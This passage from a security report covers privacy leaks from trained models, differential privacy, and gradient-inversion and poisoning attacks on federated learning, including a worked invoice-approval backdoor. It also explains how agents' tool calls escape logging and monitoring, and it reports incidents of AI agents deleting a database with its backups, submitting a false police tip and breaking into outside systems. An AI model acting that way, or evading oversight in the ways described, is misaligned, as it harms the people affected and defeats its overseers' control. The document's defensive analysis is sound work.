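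When the models trained once on an amount of data suited to their size, as large models commonly do, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training on the same data repeatedly raised it. One small model scored 0.62 after one pass through its data and 0.74 after two passes through half as much data. Another rose from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes. This makes the company's plan riskier, because fine-tuning often involves several passes through a small dataset.

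Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be training data for one model, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore identify a training record without being able to extract it from the model, so a test for one of these leaks cannot replace a test for the other.

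The target models were small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Within the range tested, bigger models were not always more vulnerable, but vulnerability rose steadily with size when the amount of training data was fixed, as it is for most companies. This finding supports OWASP's advice to prefer a smaller model where the task allows.

### Why encryption, access rights and deletion leave this open

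**Example – A deleted complaint**

An employee sends HR a complaint about a manager. The company then fine-tunes its AI assistant on a mail archive that includes the complaint. When the matter is settled, HR deletes the message from the mailbox, the archive and the backups. Later, someone in another department asks the assistant to draft a complaint about the same manager. The draft repeats two sentences of the original, including a medical detail.

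Encryption at rest protected the archive until the training software, which had permission, decrypted it. Encryption in transit protected the draft from interception while it was being sent to the wrong person. Access rights kept that person out of HR's mailbox, but the company let everyone use the assistant. OWASP notes that once data is in a generative model, nobody can enforce the original differences in who may see it. HR's deletion was also thorough, but it could not change the model's parameters.

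In the terms used earlier, these controls are ineffective against this attack, not missing.

*SAFE-AI* treats a model changed by sensitive information as sensitive itself, and Kressel and colleagues point out that this rule also affects software development. Teams normally build and test in a less protected environment, then move the result into a more protected one. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a long-standing set of rules for classified information, sensitive information should not flow the other way. If the company fine-tunes its assistant on live mail, a developer who copies the model back to a test server also moves information from that mail.

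Under a strict reading of access rights, nobody should use a model unless they may read everything it was trained on. Few companies could accept that for an assistant trained on all staff mail. They could instead train separate models for separate departments, or keep sensitive documents out of training and let the assistant retrieve them when needed. Retrieval has its own risks, as EchoLeak showed. But the software can check the user's rights at each search, and deleting a document removes it from later answers.

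### The dispute over model inversion

The classic example of model inversion is an attack on a face recognition system. The attacker submits an image, notes the system's confidence score for a particular person, and adjusts the image to raise that score. After many rounds, the image may resemble the photographs of that person in the training data.

Model inversion fits language models poorly. They don't usually have a label for each person, commercial services restrict access to their probabilities, and an attacker who wants text can ask the model for it. The older OWASP guide told organisations with generative models to ignore model inversion. The current OWASP overview is more cautious, rating model inversion and membership inference as "typically low to zero risks for GenAI". However, under its questions for identifying threats, anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model on sensitive data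 should consider inversion, with no exception for generative models.

Much of the disagreement is about what "inversion" means. A low rating is reasonable for most language models if the term covers only the classic technique, but the books recovered by Ahmed and colleagues are a clear counterexample if it covers any reconstruction of training data. OWASP rates that kind of leak as more likely for generative models than for others, but lists it under disclosure in model output, so a reader who looks up only "inversion" could miss it.

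The low rating for membership inference has better support for general models trained once on huge datasets than for a company's own fine-tuned version. On the same page, OWASP plays down copying by describing remnants of existing works in a model's output as more of a coincidence, which is hard to reconcile with a model that reproduces nearly all of a novel.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person by comparing two situations: the training data includes that person, or it does not. Let D and D′ be two such datasets and let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

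Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) controls how far the two probabilities can differ, and delta (δ) is a very small extra allowance. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "yes, this person was in the data". If the person was in the data, the probability of a yes is the attacker's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

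true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table ignores δ and assumes that the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a bound above 100%, so it rules nothing out. This does not mean that an attack would succeed, because the bound covers every possible attacker, including one with unlimited computing power, and real attacks are less effective. The attacks by Hayes and colleagues had limited success even on models trained without differential privacy.

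A large ε can protect against extraction even when it gives no useful limit on membership inference. Suppose one person's data contains a random nine-digit number. If the model is trained without that data, an attacker has a one in a billion chance of guessing the number. Training on the data at ε = 8 can raise this chance to at most about three in a million, again ignoring δ. The right value of ε therefore depends on which attack the company is worried about.

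To train a model this way, the software calculates how each example would change the parameters, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, and training usually needs more computation to compensate. Google reported that VaultGemma, a small language model it released in September 2025 with an ε of at most 2, performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Using differential privacy to fine-tune an existing model generally reduces accuracy less, but it protects only the fine-tuning data.

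Many systems protect each example rather than each person, so a person's protection weakens as they contribute more examples. If the company trains with ε = 1 per email, an employee who wrote eight of the emails has a guarantee of only ε = 8. A secret that many colleagues discuss has even weaker protection.

NIST's catalogue includes differential privacy as enhancement SI-19(6). It requires the organisation to add random noise to the results of mathematical operations before reporting them, and NIST's discussion mentions machine learning and the loss of accuracy. But the control is untailored, because it doesn't require the organisation to specify ε, δ or the unit of protection. Two companies could both claim to meet it, one with ε = 1 and the other with an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

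### Filtering, deduplication and unlearning

**Output filtering** checks the model's answers before the user sees them. A filter can look for patterns such as phone numbers, or compare the answer with an index of the training data. Output filters reduced the amount of text that Liu and colleagues recovered from Gemini 2.5 Pro in some tests, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted long passages from commercial services that had safeguards against such extraction.

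OWASP lists several limits of output filters. A filter can miss a short or reworded disclosure, and an attacker may get the model to encode the answer. Some filters check a streamed answer piece by piece, so a password split across two pieces gets through. Holding the text back until the check is complete fixes this but makes the user wait longer. False alarms block legitimate answers. To compare answers with the training data, the company has to keep an index of data that its retention rules may require it to delete. A filter gives no protection once somebody has the parameter file.

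**Deduplication** removes repeated text before training. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes repetition as one of the clearest predictors of memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee and colleagues reported that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy.

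Deduplication matters more for a mail archive than for most datasets, because each reply tends to quote the whole conversation beneath it. Software that removes only exact copies will miss many of these repeats. Deduplication also cannot protect a message that the model memorises from a single copy, and ten training passes over a deduplicated archive bring back much of the repetition.

**Unlearning** tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. This can cost millions of dollars for a large general model, but the company in the example only fine-tuned one. If it keeps the original model and a clean record of its fine-tuning data, it can remove the complaint from that data and fine-tune again for much less.

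Methods that need less computation adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing the unwanted text. It is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Liu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 405B before and after it was trained to be an assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced books and the later one hardly did, but fine-tuning the later version brought most of the text back. The experiment did not test unlearning, but it shows why failing to extract the complaint with a few prompts is weak evidence that it has been removed. A convincing test would at least try to recover the complaint by further training.

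### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. A company can run an anonymous model without processing the personal data used to train it. If the model is not anonymous, the company needs a legal basis to use it, and people may have rights over the personal data it contains.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses this question. The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the national data protection authorities, and the Irish authority had asked for its view. It rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous, because that data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

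- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data, given all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A low average AUC is not enough, because an average across millions of records could hide a few people whose details the model outputs when prompted. The assessment must also consider direct access to the model and accidental disclosure of the model itself, so a company cannot rely on an output filter alone.

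The EDPB leaves national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They may expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one open to the public. They can consider how the company chose and reduced its training data, whether it used differential privacy, and how well the model resists known attacks. No single measure is decisive, and the opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so a company cannot make its model legally anonymous just by choosing a particular ε.

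In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The case was about written comments that a public body had passed to a consultancy, not about AI. A company that obtains a model from a supplier might still try to rely on the ruling, but its argument would be weak if the model outputs names when prompted.

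A German court has gone further in a copyright case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it found that works memorised in a model can be infringing copies, as can the model's output. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026, and copyright law applies different tests from the GDPR. But if other courts follow the ruling, a company could be liable for works stored in its model's parameters, even if its filters stop users from seeing them.

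## Does federated learning protect the data it keeps in place?

Federated learning only partly protects data. Participants keep their raw data, but the updates they send can reveal enough to reconstruct some of it. Any participant can also sabotage the shared model.

Federated learning is a privacy measure that developers used for predictive keyboards on phones years before ChatGPT. Organisations now fine-tune language models this way, and catalogues tend to list it as a safeguard. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* includes it as a control, but warns that it lowers the risk of all the data leaking while raising the risk of some of it leaking.

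### One round of federated averaging

Suppose the company and eleven others want to fine-tune a shared mail assistant, but none of them will hand over its email. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), part of a series written with the UK government, describes the usual method, federated averaging:

1. The server sends the current model to every participant.
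2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, usually for several steps.
3. Each participant sends back its new parameters, or the changes to them.
4. The server averages these into a new model and starts the next round.

Participants with more data usually count for more. If participant k trained on nₖ of the n records and ended with parameters wₖ, the new model is:

w_new = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

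A company that trains on 3,000 of 12,000 emails therefore contributes a quarter of the average.

The server receives each wₖ but none of the emails. It also has the parameters it sent out, so if a participant took a single training step, the server can work out the gradient from the difference between the two. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that participant's data changes with each parameter.

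### Recovering a record from a gradient

Reconstructing a participant's data from its update is called gradient inversion. The simplest case is a linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds a bias:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Let e be the error, meaning the rate at which the model's loss changes with y. By the chain rule, the gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone:

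∂L/∂wᵢ = e × xᵢ and ∂L/∂b = e

The server can recover each input value xᵢ by dividing the value sent for its weight by the value sent for the bias, as long as the error is not zero. If the input is (2, 3) and the error is 0.5, the participant sends (1.0, 1.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The server divides (1.0, 1.5) by 0.5 and gets the exact record, (2, 3).

Recovering records is harder in real training because participants usually train on a batch of records and combine the gradients. If the batch also contains the record (4, 1) with an error of 0.25, the gradients add up to (2.0, 1.75) and 0.75. Division now gives about (2.67, 2.33), a blend of the two records. If the participant takes several steps before replying, the server receives only the total change, and every step after the first starts from parameters the server does not have. With a large language model, the attacker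 also has to work through many layers and turn the recovered numbers back into words.

A large model also helps the attacker. The gradient of a linear layer is a sum of error-times-input products, one for each token in the batch. A layer often has a few thousand inputs, and if the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs, the attacker can use the gradient to find a limited space that contains the representations of all the tokens. The attacker can then check which words in the vocabulary have representations in that space.

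### Text recovered from language models

The DAGER attack (Petrov and colleagues, 2024) checks the vocabulary in this way and then builds up the sentences. It can reconstruct whole batches exactly, but it needs very precise gradients. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces DAGER's pass-or-fail check with a gradual search for the best fit.

They tried both attacks on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, using 16-token passages from Wikipedia and adding random noise to the gradients. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share, regardless of order. A perfect match scores 100.

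| Noise (σ) | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 1 passage | DAGER, 8 passages | TIGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

A tiny amount of noise stopped the DAGER attack completely, but a better attack could still recover most of a single passage. A company that tested its defences only against DAGER would have wrongly thought its data was safe.

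More noise may still be a good defence. In a separate test, the model's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01. Kalikman and colleagues did not run their attack with σ between 0.001 and 0.01, so a setting in that range may protect participants with little loss of accuracy. They also added the noise without capping each example's influence, as differential privacy requires, so none of these settings guarantees privacy.

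Larger batches give less protection than they once did. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) builds a pool of likely tokens, assembles candidate sentences from it, and selects the set of sentences whose gradients best add up to the observed gradient. Li and Li tested the attack on GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model, with film reviews of up to 512 tokens. For batches of 16 reviews, SOMP scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, a similar measure that takes word order into account, while DAGER scored 31.6. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

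The attack also needs little computing power. On the much smaller GPT-2, a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Li and Li report that substantial information leaked even when participants took several local steps. These attacks do not recover a company's whole mail archive from one update, but the server receives a new update every round, and a few recovered emails could do serious harm.

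Many federations now use LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters. This makes the updates much smaller, but they can still expose participants' data. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a malicious server can send out a tampered model that makes participants' data show up in the gradients they return. Kalikman and colleagues note that participants who inspect the model may detect such tampering. Their own attack only needs a server that follows the rules and analyses what it receives.

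Defences are improving too. *AEGIS* (2026) masks parts of the gradient and reports that ROUGE-1 fell from at least 0.87 to at most 0.005, where 1 is a perfect match. That result covers only the attacks the paper considered, and DAGER's failure against light noise shows that such results are weak evidence of how a defence will fare against the next attack.

In June 2025, after DAGER but before the 2026 attacks, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, written with the Spanish data protection authority. The EDPS (2025) was less concerned about the risk and expected reconstruction from updates to be impossible in most cases. It still advised organisations not to assume that updates are anonymous, and to assess the risk when they design the system. The 2026 attacks strengthen that advice, particularly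 for small batches.

### Sabotage by a participant

The server has no access to the data used to compute an update, so it cannot check that the data is genuine. A participant can train on false examples (data poisoning) or alter the update itself (model poisoning).

Averaging dilutes each participant's influence, but an attacker can compensate by sending a larger change. With twelve equally weighted participants, an attacker that wants to move a parameter by 0.1 can send a change of 1.2. If participants are weighted by how much data they report having, the attacker can also overstate its number of emails.

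**Example – An invoice that is always approved**

One of the twelve companies trains its copy of the assistant to mark an invoice as approved whenever the email contains a certain reference number, and to handle all other mail normally. The new model passes the server's tests on ordinary messages, so the server sends it to everyone. That company can now email invoices with the reference number to the other eleven companies, and their assistants will mark them as approved.

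This is a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that a test set will not reveal the behaviour if the trigger is missing from the set.

Robust aggregation limits the damage by replacing the average with a calculation that extreme values affect less. Suppose four honest participants propose changes of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 to one parameter, and an attacker proposes −5.00. The attacker pulls the average down to −0.916, but the median, or middle value, is 0.10.

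The median has drawbacks even when every participant is honest. If honest updates vary around the right value in a bell curve, the median of many updates has about 57% more variance than their average, so the federation would need about 57% more participants for the same precision. The shared model may also learn little from a member whose data is unusual but genuine, such as the only company that writes in Finnish.

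The median doesn't stop every attack either. An attacker that keeps its values within the range of honest participants' values can still push the model in a chosen direction, but more slowly. Attackers who control more than half the participants also control the median. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers and list Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, among the main threats to federated learning.

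### Secure aggregation hides the saboteur too

Secure aggregation hides each participant's update from the server, which sees only the combined update. In one version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If their updates are 3 and 5 and the random number is 70, they send 73 and −65. Neither number reveals the original update, but they add up to 8, the correct total.

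The extra traffic is moderate. Bonawitz and colleagues, who proposed a widely used protocol in 2017, calculated that 1,024 participants with about a million values each would send 1.73 times as much data as without protection. NIST describes two alternatives:

- Participants can use homomorphic encryption, which lets the server add up updates without decrypting them. Somebody other than the server then has to hold the key and must not collude with it.
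- The server can process updates in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. Everyone then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.

Hiding individual updates does not remove all leakage. In a federation of two, each company can subtract its own update from the combined update to obtain the other's. In a larger federation, if every participant takes a single training step, the combined update is the gradient of one larger batch. Twelve companies with eight emails each produce a batch of 96, and Li and Li recovered some text from even larger batches. However, they did not test secure aggregation, and an attacker might not be able to tell which company a recovered email came from.

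The sum of the participants' updates can also expose one participant directly. If only one company has a non-zero value at some position in its update, the sum at that position is that company's value. *AEGIS* explains that one part of a language model's gradient has non-zero rows only for tokens in the input. A product name that only one company uses could therefore stand out. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adds protection for individual positions, with overhead it describes as acceptable.

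Secure aggregation also conflicts with the defences against sabotage. In the example with five participants, the server could calculate only the total, −4.58, and not the median, which requires the separate values. The total would show that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. If the attacker had sent −0.50 instead, the total would have been −0.08, which might pass for a normal result. GovTech Singapore's *Privacy and Security Controls* lists poisoned updates among the problems that secure aggregation does not solve.

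Even a server that can see every update may struggle to identify an attacker. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) notes that a malicious participant often looks no different from an honest one with poor data. The UK and US governments ran prize challenges for privacy-preserving federated learning, but the datasets contained no poisoned data, and entries did not have to withstand participants who broke the protocol arbitrarily. Success in those challenges is therefore little evidence that a system can resist sabotage.

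### Combining the defences

Some systems check updates without revealing them. In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' EIFFeL, participants prove cryptographically that their updates pass an agreed test, such as a limit on size. With 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, a round of training took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without an attack. That model recognised handwritten digits and was tiny compared with a language model, so training the mail assistant this way could take far longer. NIST reported in December 2024 that much of this research had not reached practical software libraries.

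A secure enclave could compare updates privately and release only the result. The federation could also divide its twelve members into four groups of three, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the four totals. Grouping makes sabotage easier to contain, but it hides each company's update among only three instead of twelve.

Secure aggregation reduces the total noise needed to protect individuals. Suppose the combined update needs noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the server has access to each update, each of the K participants must add that much noise, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √K × σ. With secure aggregation, the server has access only to the total, so each participant can add noise with a standard deviation of σ/√K, which gives σ in the total. For 100 participants, that is a tenth of the noise in the total without secure aggregation.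 The calculation assumes that every participant adds their share of the noise and that nobody reveals theirs to the server.

Differential privacy can also limit poisoning, because it caps the size of each contribution. An attacker who sends a change of 1.2 has little effect if the cap is 0.1. But a server that cannot see individual updates cannot enforce the cap without a system like EIFFeL. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) found that varying the amount of noise during training made it feasible to balance privacy, resistance to poisoning and model performance.

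Vetting participants does not reduce accuracy, but it suits only some federations. Twelve companies can sign a contract, agree on security requirements and audit one another, but nobody can do this with a million phone owners. The EDPS notes that phone owners also generally lack an organisation's expertise and resources for security. It suggests that the server could ask for statistics about each participant's data, or measure whether each participant's update improves the combined model. However, a dishonest participant can invent the statistics, and the second check works only if the server can see each update separately. Vetting also does not stop an intruder who has taken over an honest participant's systems.

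All of these measures protect the training process, but the finished model can still reveal training data it memorised. Every participant receives a copy of the model, with full access to its parameters.

### What the catalogues cover

The table shows what each safeguard does in the twelve companies' federation and which kind of gap it leaves.

| Safeguard | SP 800-53 | What happens in federated learning | Gap |
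|---|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | SI-12(1), SI-12(2) | The emails stay in place, but the text does not settle whether an update counts as personal information | Untailored |
| Transmission security | SC-8 | Encryption protects the update until it reaches the server, which may be the attacker | Ineffective |
| Agreements on information exchange | CA-3 | The companies can set security terms, but have no guidance on vetting or batch size | Untailored |
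| Supply chain provenance | SR-4 | Records can show who sent an update, but not whether it is honest | Untailored |
| Secure aggregation | None | Nothing requires the server to see only totals | Missing |
| Robust aggregation | None | Nothing requires a limit on one participant's influence | Missing |

Minimisation is the entry most likely to mislead an assessor. The EDPS says that federated learning may support minimisation because less data leaves each participant, but that local training still uses the same amount of personal data. An assessor who only confirms that no emails left a participant's systems would miss the information in the model updates it shares.

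NIST has started to adapt some of these controls. In January 2026, it published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify (NIST, 2026). The candidate controls include CA-3, SI-12(2), SR-4 and differential privacy. The outline does not mention federated learning, but NIST describes the list as incomplete and plans separate overlays for generative AI and for AI developers.

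The OWASP AI Exchange says that ISO/IEC standards do not yet cover federated learning either. It considers the supplier controls in ISO/IEC 27002 broadly adequate for AI, except that they do not cover data provenance. Provenance controls are especially hard to add in a federation, because the participants joined on the condition that nobody else would see their data.

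## Why can an AI agent's tool use go unmonitored?

An agent's tool call passes through several pieces of software, and each one records only part of what happens. If the agent works under an employee's login or a shared key, those records can look normal even when nobody asked for the action. SP 800-53 already requires logging and access control, but it does not specify how to apply them to a program that chooses its own actions.

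### The path of a tool call

Suppose the company assistant has drafted its reply to the supplier and is ready to send it.

1. The model writes a tool call that names the mail tool and gives the recipient, subject and message. Nothing has left the company yet.
2. The agent software, often called a harness, reads that text and checks that the tool exists and the values have the right format. It may also ask the employee to approve the call.
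3. A connector turns the call into a request that the mail system understands. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how agent software finds and calls outside tools.
4. The software attaches a credential, such as a key or a token, which determines whose permissions apply.
5. The mail system checks the credential, sends the message and returns a result, which the agent software adds to the context window.

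The table shows what each layer can record if somebody has switched logging on.

| Layer | What it can record | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The employee's request, the text the model read, each tool call and its result | What the tool did after it received the call |
| Connector | The request it received and passed on | The employee's original request |
| Identity provider, which issues credentials | Who received a token, when, and what it allows | What the holder did with it |
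| Mail system | The account, time, recipient and outcome | Whether a person or an agent acted, and why |
| Computer and network | Programs run, files opened, addresses contacted | The content of encrypted traffic |

An investigator who finds a suspicious message in the mail log can easily trace it back to a request if every layer stores the same task number. Otherwise, the investigator has to match entries by time. If 40 assistants share an account and each makes 90 calls an hour, the account makes one call a second. If the clocks can differ by two seconds in either direction, each entry in the mail log has about four possible matches.

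Sometimes the agent software's records have no entries that match the mail system's, because many agents can write and run short programs. If the assistant writes a script that sends 300 messages, the agent software may record one tool call ("run this script") while the mail system records 300 messages.

### How an action escapes notice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes most of the ways an agent's tool use can go unmonitored. Its scenarios are invented and it does not estimate how often they happen, so it is better evidence of what to check than of how large the risk is.

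The simplest reason is that nobody registered the agent. An employee can install one on a laptop and connect it to the company's email without telling the security team, which then has no reason to look for it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, points out that agents running on employees' own machines make a central register hard to keep.

Shared and long-lived credentials create risks even when agents are registered. According to NIST, people now commonly give agents their own passwords and other credentials, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for what the agent does. Developers also often give agents a static API key, a fixed string that lets anyone who holds it use a service without proving who they are. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a thief may be able to use a stolen key until it expires,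 which could be a year later.

The next failure is a permission check that happens only once. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access when it starts up, and the system stores that approval. An attacker later takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent still relies on the stored approval, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a new check for each request. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

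**The confused deputy**

An agent becomes a confused deputy, in the sense used earlier for prompt injection, when nobody checks what the requester is allowed to do. If the receiving system checks only that the agent's credential allows an action, a requester can use the agent to do things the requester isn't permitted to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the requester could not have deleted the logs directly. A system that allowed only actions permitted to both the agent and the requester would have refused to delete them.

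That check does not stop the hostile email in the company's inbox. The assistant is working for an employee who may open the contract and send mail, so the theft falls within both A and R. It falls outside T, but somebody has to define T, and the assistant works out its steps as it goes. The alternative described earlier is to give the assistant only the rights of the email's sender.

**Logs that look legitimate**

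In another scenario from the joint guidance, a procurement agent has access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments. Every entry in the audit log carries the agent's trusted identity, so nothing triggers an alert. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help much either, because this agent normally approves payments.

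**Tools outside the monitoring boundary**

A company may log everything its AI agent does and still know little about what a tool does after the agent calls it. If the agent sends a contract to another firm's translation tool, the company can record the request but not whether the tool kept a copy. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a compromised agent could use tools to take data out unnoticed, and that a faulty tool could leak data by accident.

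Tools also influence the agent. A malicious tool can return injected instructions in its result. Models read each tool's description when choosing between tools, and they choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a tool with a name similar to a genuine one's. The six agencies therefore recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with descriptions in a standard, neutral format.

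Even complete logs may not show who was responsible. Agents can pass work to other agents or create new ones, each with its own log and a limited view of the task. The same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs, so errors are hard to reproduce. Long reasoning and repeated context also make the logs very large, and agents can act faster than people can follow. The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The company assistant would probably not meet that standard, because it reads contracts and writes to outsiders.

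### Three cases from 2026

An AI agent deleted a production database and its backups at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the agent did this in response to mismatched credentials it encountered during a routine task. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm.

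To protect the database, the company needed a check before the command ran, or backups that the agent's credential could not delete. Better logs would not have saved it, because they would have recorded the deletion after it happened. Monitoring prevents harm only if it can interrupt an action, or if the harm builds up slowly enough for somebody to step in.

In Philadelphia, the action itself went unrecognised. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the police department's page about unsolved murders, falsely suggesting that it had seen someone matching a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things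 and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police already had a record of it, but their system had flagged it as spam and investigators never received it. Nothing identified it as the work of an AI agent. A receiving system's log is of limited use if it doesn't show whether a message came from an agent or a member of the public.

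Anthropic had also found more serious cases in its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

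A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that the first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a separate batch. The wider search covered roughly 481 million. Anthropic had recorded the break-in when it happened, but for about seven months nobody checked that record for this kind of incident. A company that keeps fewer records might never have found it.

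### What SP 800-53 already requires

Three families of controls in NIST's catalogue relate directly to tool calls: Access Control (AC), Audit and Accountability (AU), and Identification and Authentication (IA). The table lists the most relevant controls and shows whether each is in the moderate baseline, which the company started from.

| Control | What it requires | What it leaves open for agents | Moderate baseline |
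|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, Account Management | Define the types of account allowed, assign managers and review accounts | Whether an agent gets its own account or borrows an employee's | Yes |
| AC-24, Access Control Decisions | Apply access decisions to each request before enforcing them | Whether a request means a whole task or a single tool call | No |
| AU-3, Content of Audit Records | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | Whether to record the prompt, the tool's input values, and both the agent and the employee | Yes |
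| AU-9, Protection of Audit Information | Protect logs from unauthorised access, change and deletion | What to do about an agent whose authorised access includes the logs | Yes |
| AU-10, Non-repudiation | Keep evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, took an action | How to show which of the two chose it | No |
| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | Identify services and applications before they communicate | Whether each running copy of an agent needs its own identity | No |

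Most of these controls are untailored in the sense used earlier. One assessor could reasonably read AU-3 as requiring the agent's identity, since the agent is involved in the event, while another could accept a record that names only the employee. AU-10 matters more for an agent than for a payroll program, because its wording groups a person with a process acting for that person, and an agent's goals may differ from the person's.

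The other problem is that NIST's low, moderate and high baselines all leave out AC-24 and IA-9, the controls that come closest to what the joint guidance recommends. AU-10 appears only in the high baseline. The company can add all three when it tailors its baseline, without waiting for a new catalogue.

STIGViewer's copy of the control, *System Monitoring*, shows that SI-4 is in all three baselines. SI-4 requires the organisation to detect attacks, unauthorised connections and unauthorised use, by methods the organisation specifies. The PocketOS deletion was not an attack, and if the agent had blanket permission to delete things, the use may have been authorised. Somebody has to decide what an agent may do before a monitor can detect when the agent does something else.

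### The October 2026 practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order requires the term. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices are intended for organisations that train and test such agents, particularly before release. They may also apply to companies that use the agents.

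The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These rules may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor.

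According to the National Law Review, a control incident differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident in that the AI system causes the trouble, not someone attacking a system. Incident teams already have procedures for attacks, so it makes sense to write separate ones for an agent that departs from its task without an attacker.

The distinction is harder to use during an incident. Suppose the company discovers that its assistant sent a contract to a stranger. Nobody knows whether this was a control incident until somebody has read the transcript and found the hostile email. In either case, the company should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and preserve the evidence without waiting for the classification. It should also monitor injected actions, even though they fall outside the definition of a control incident.

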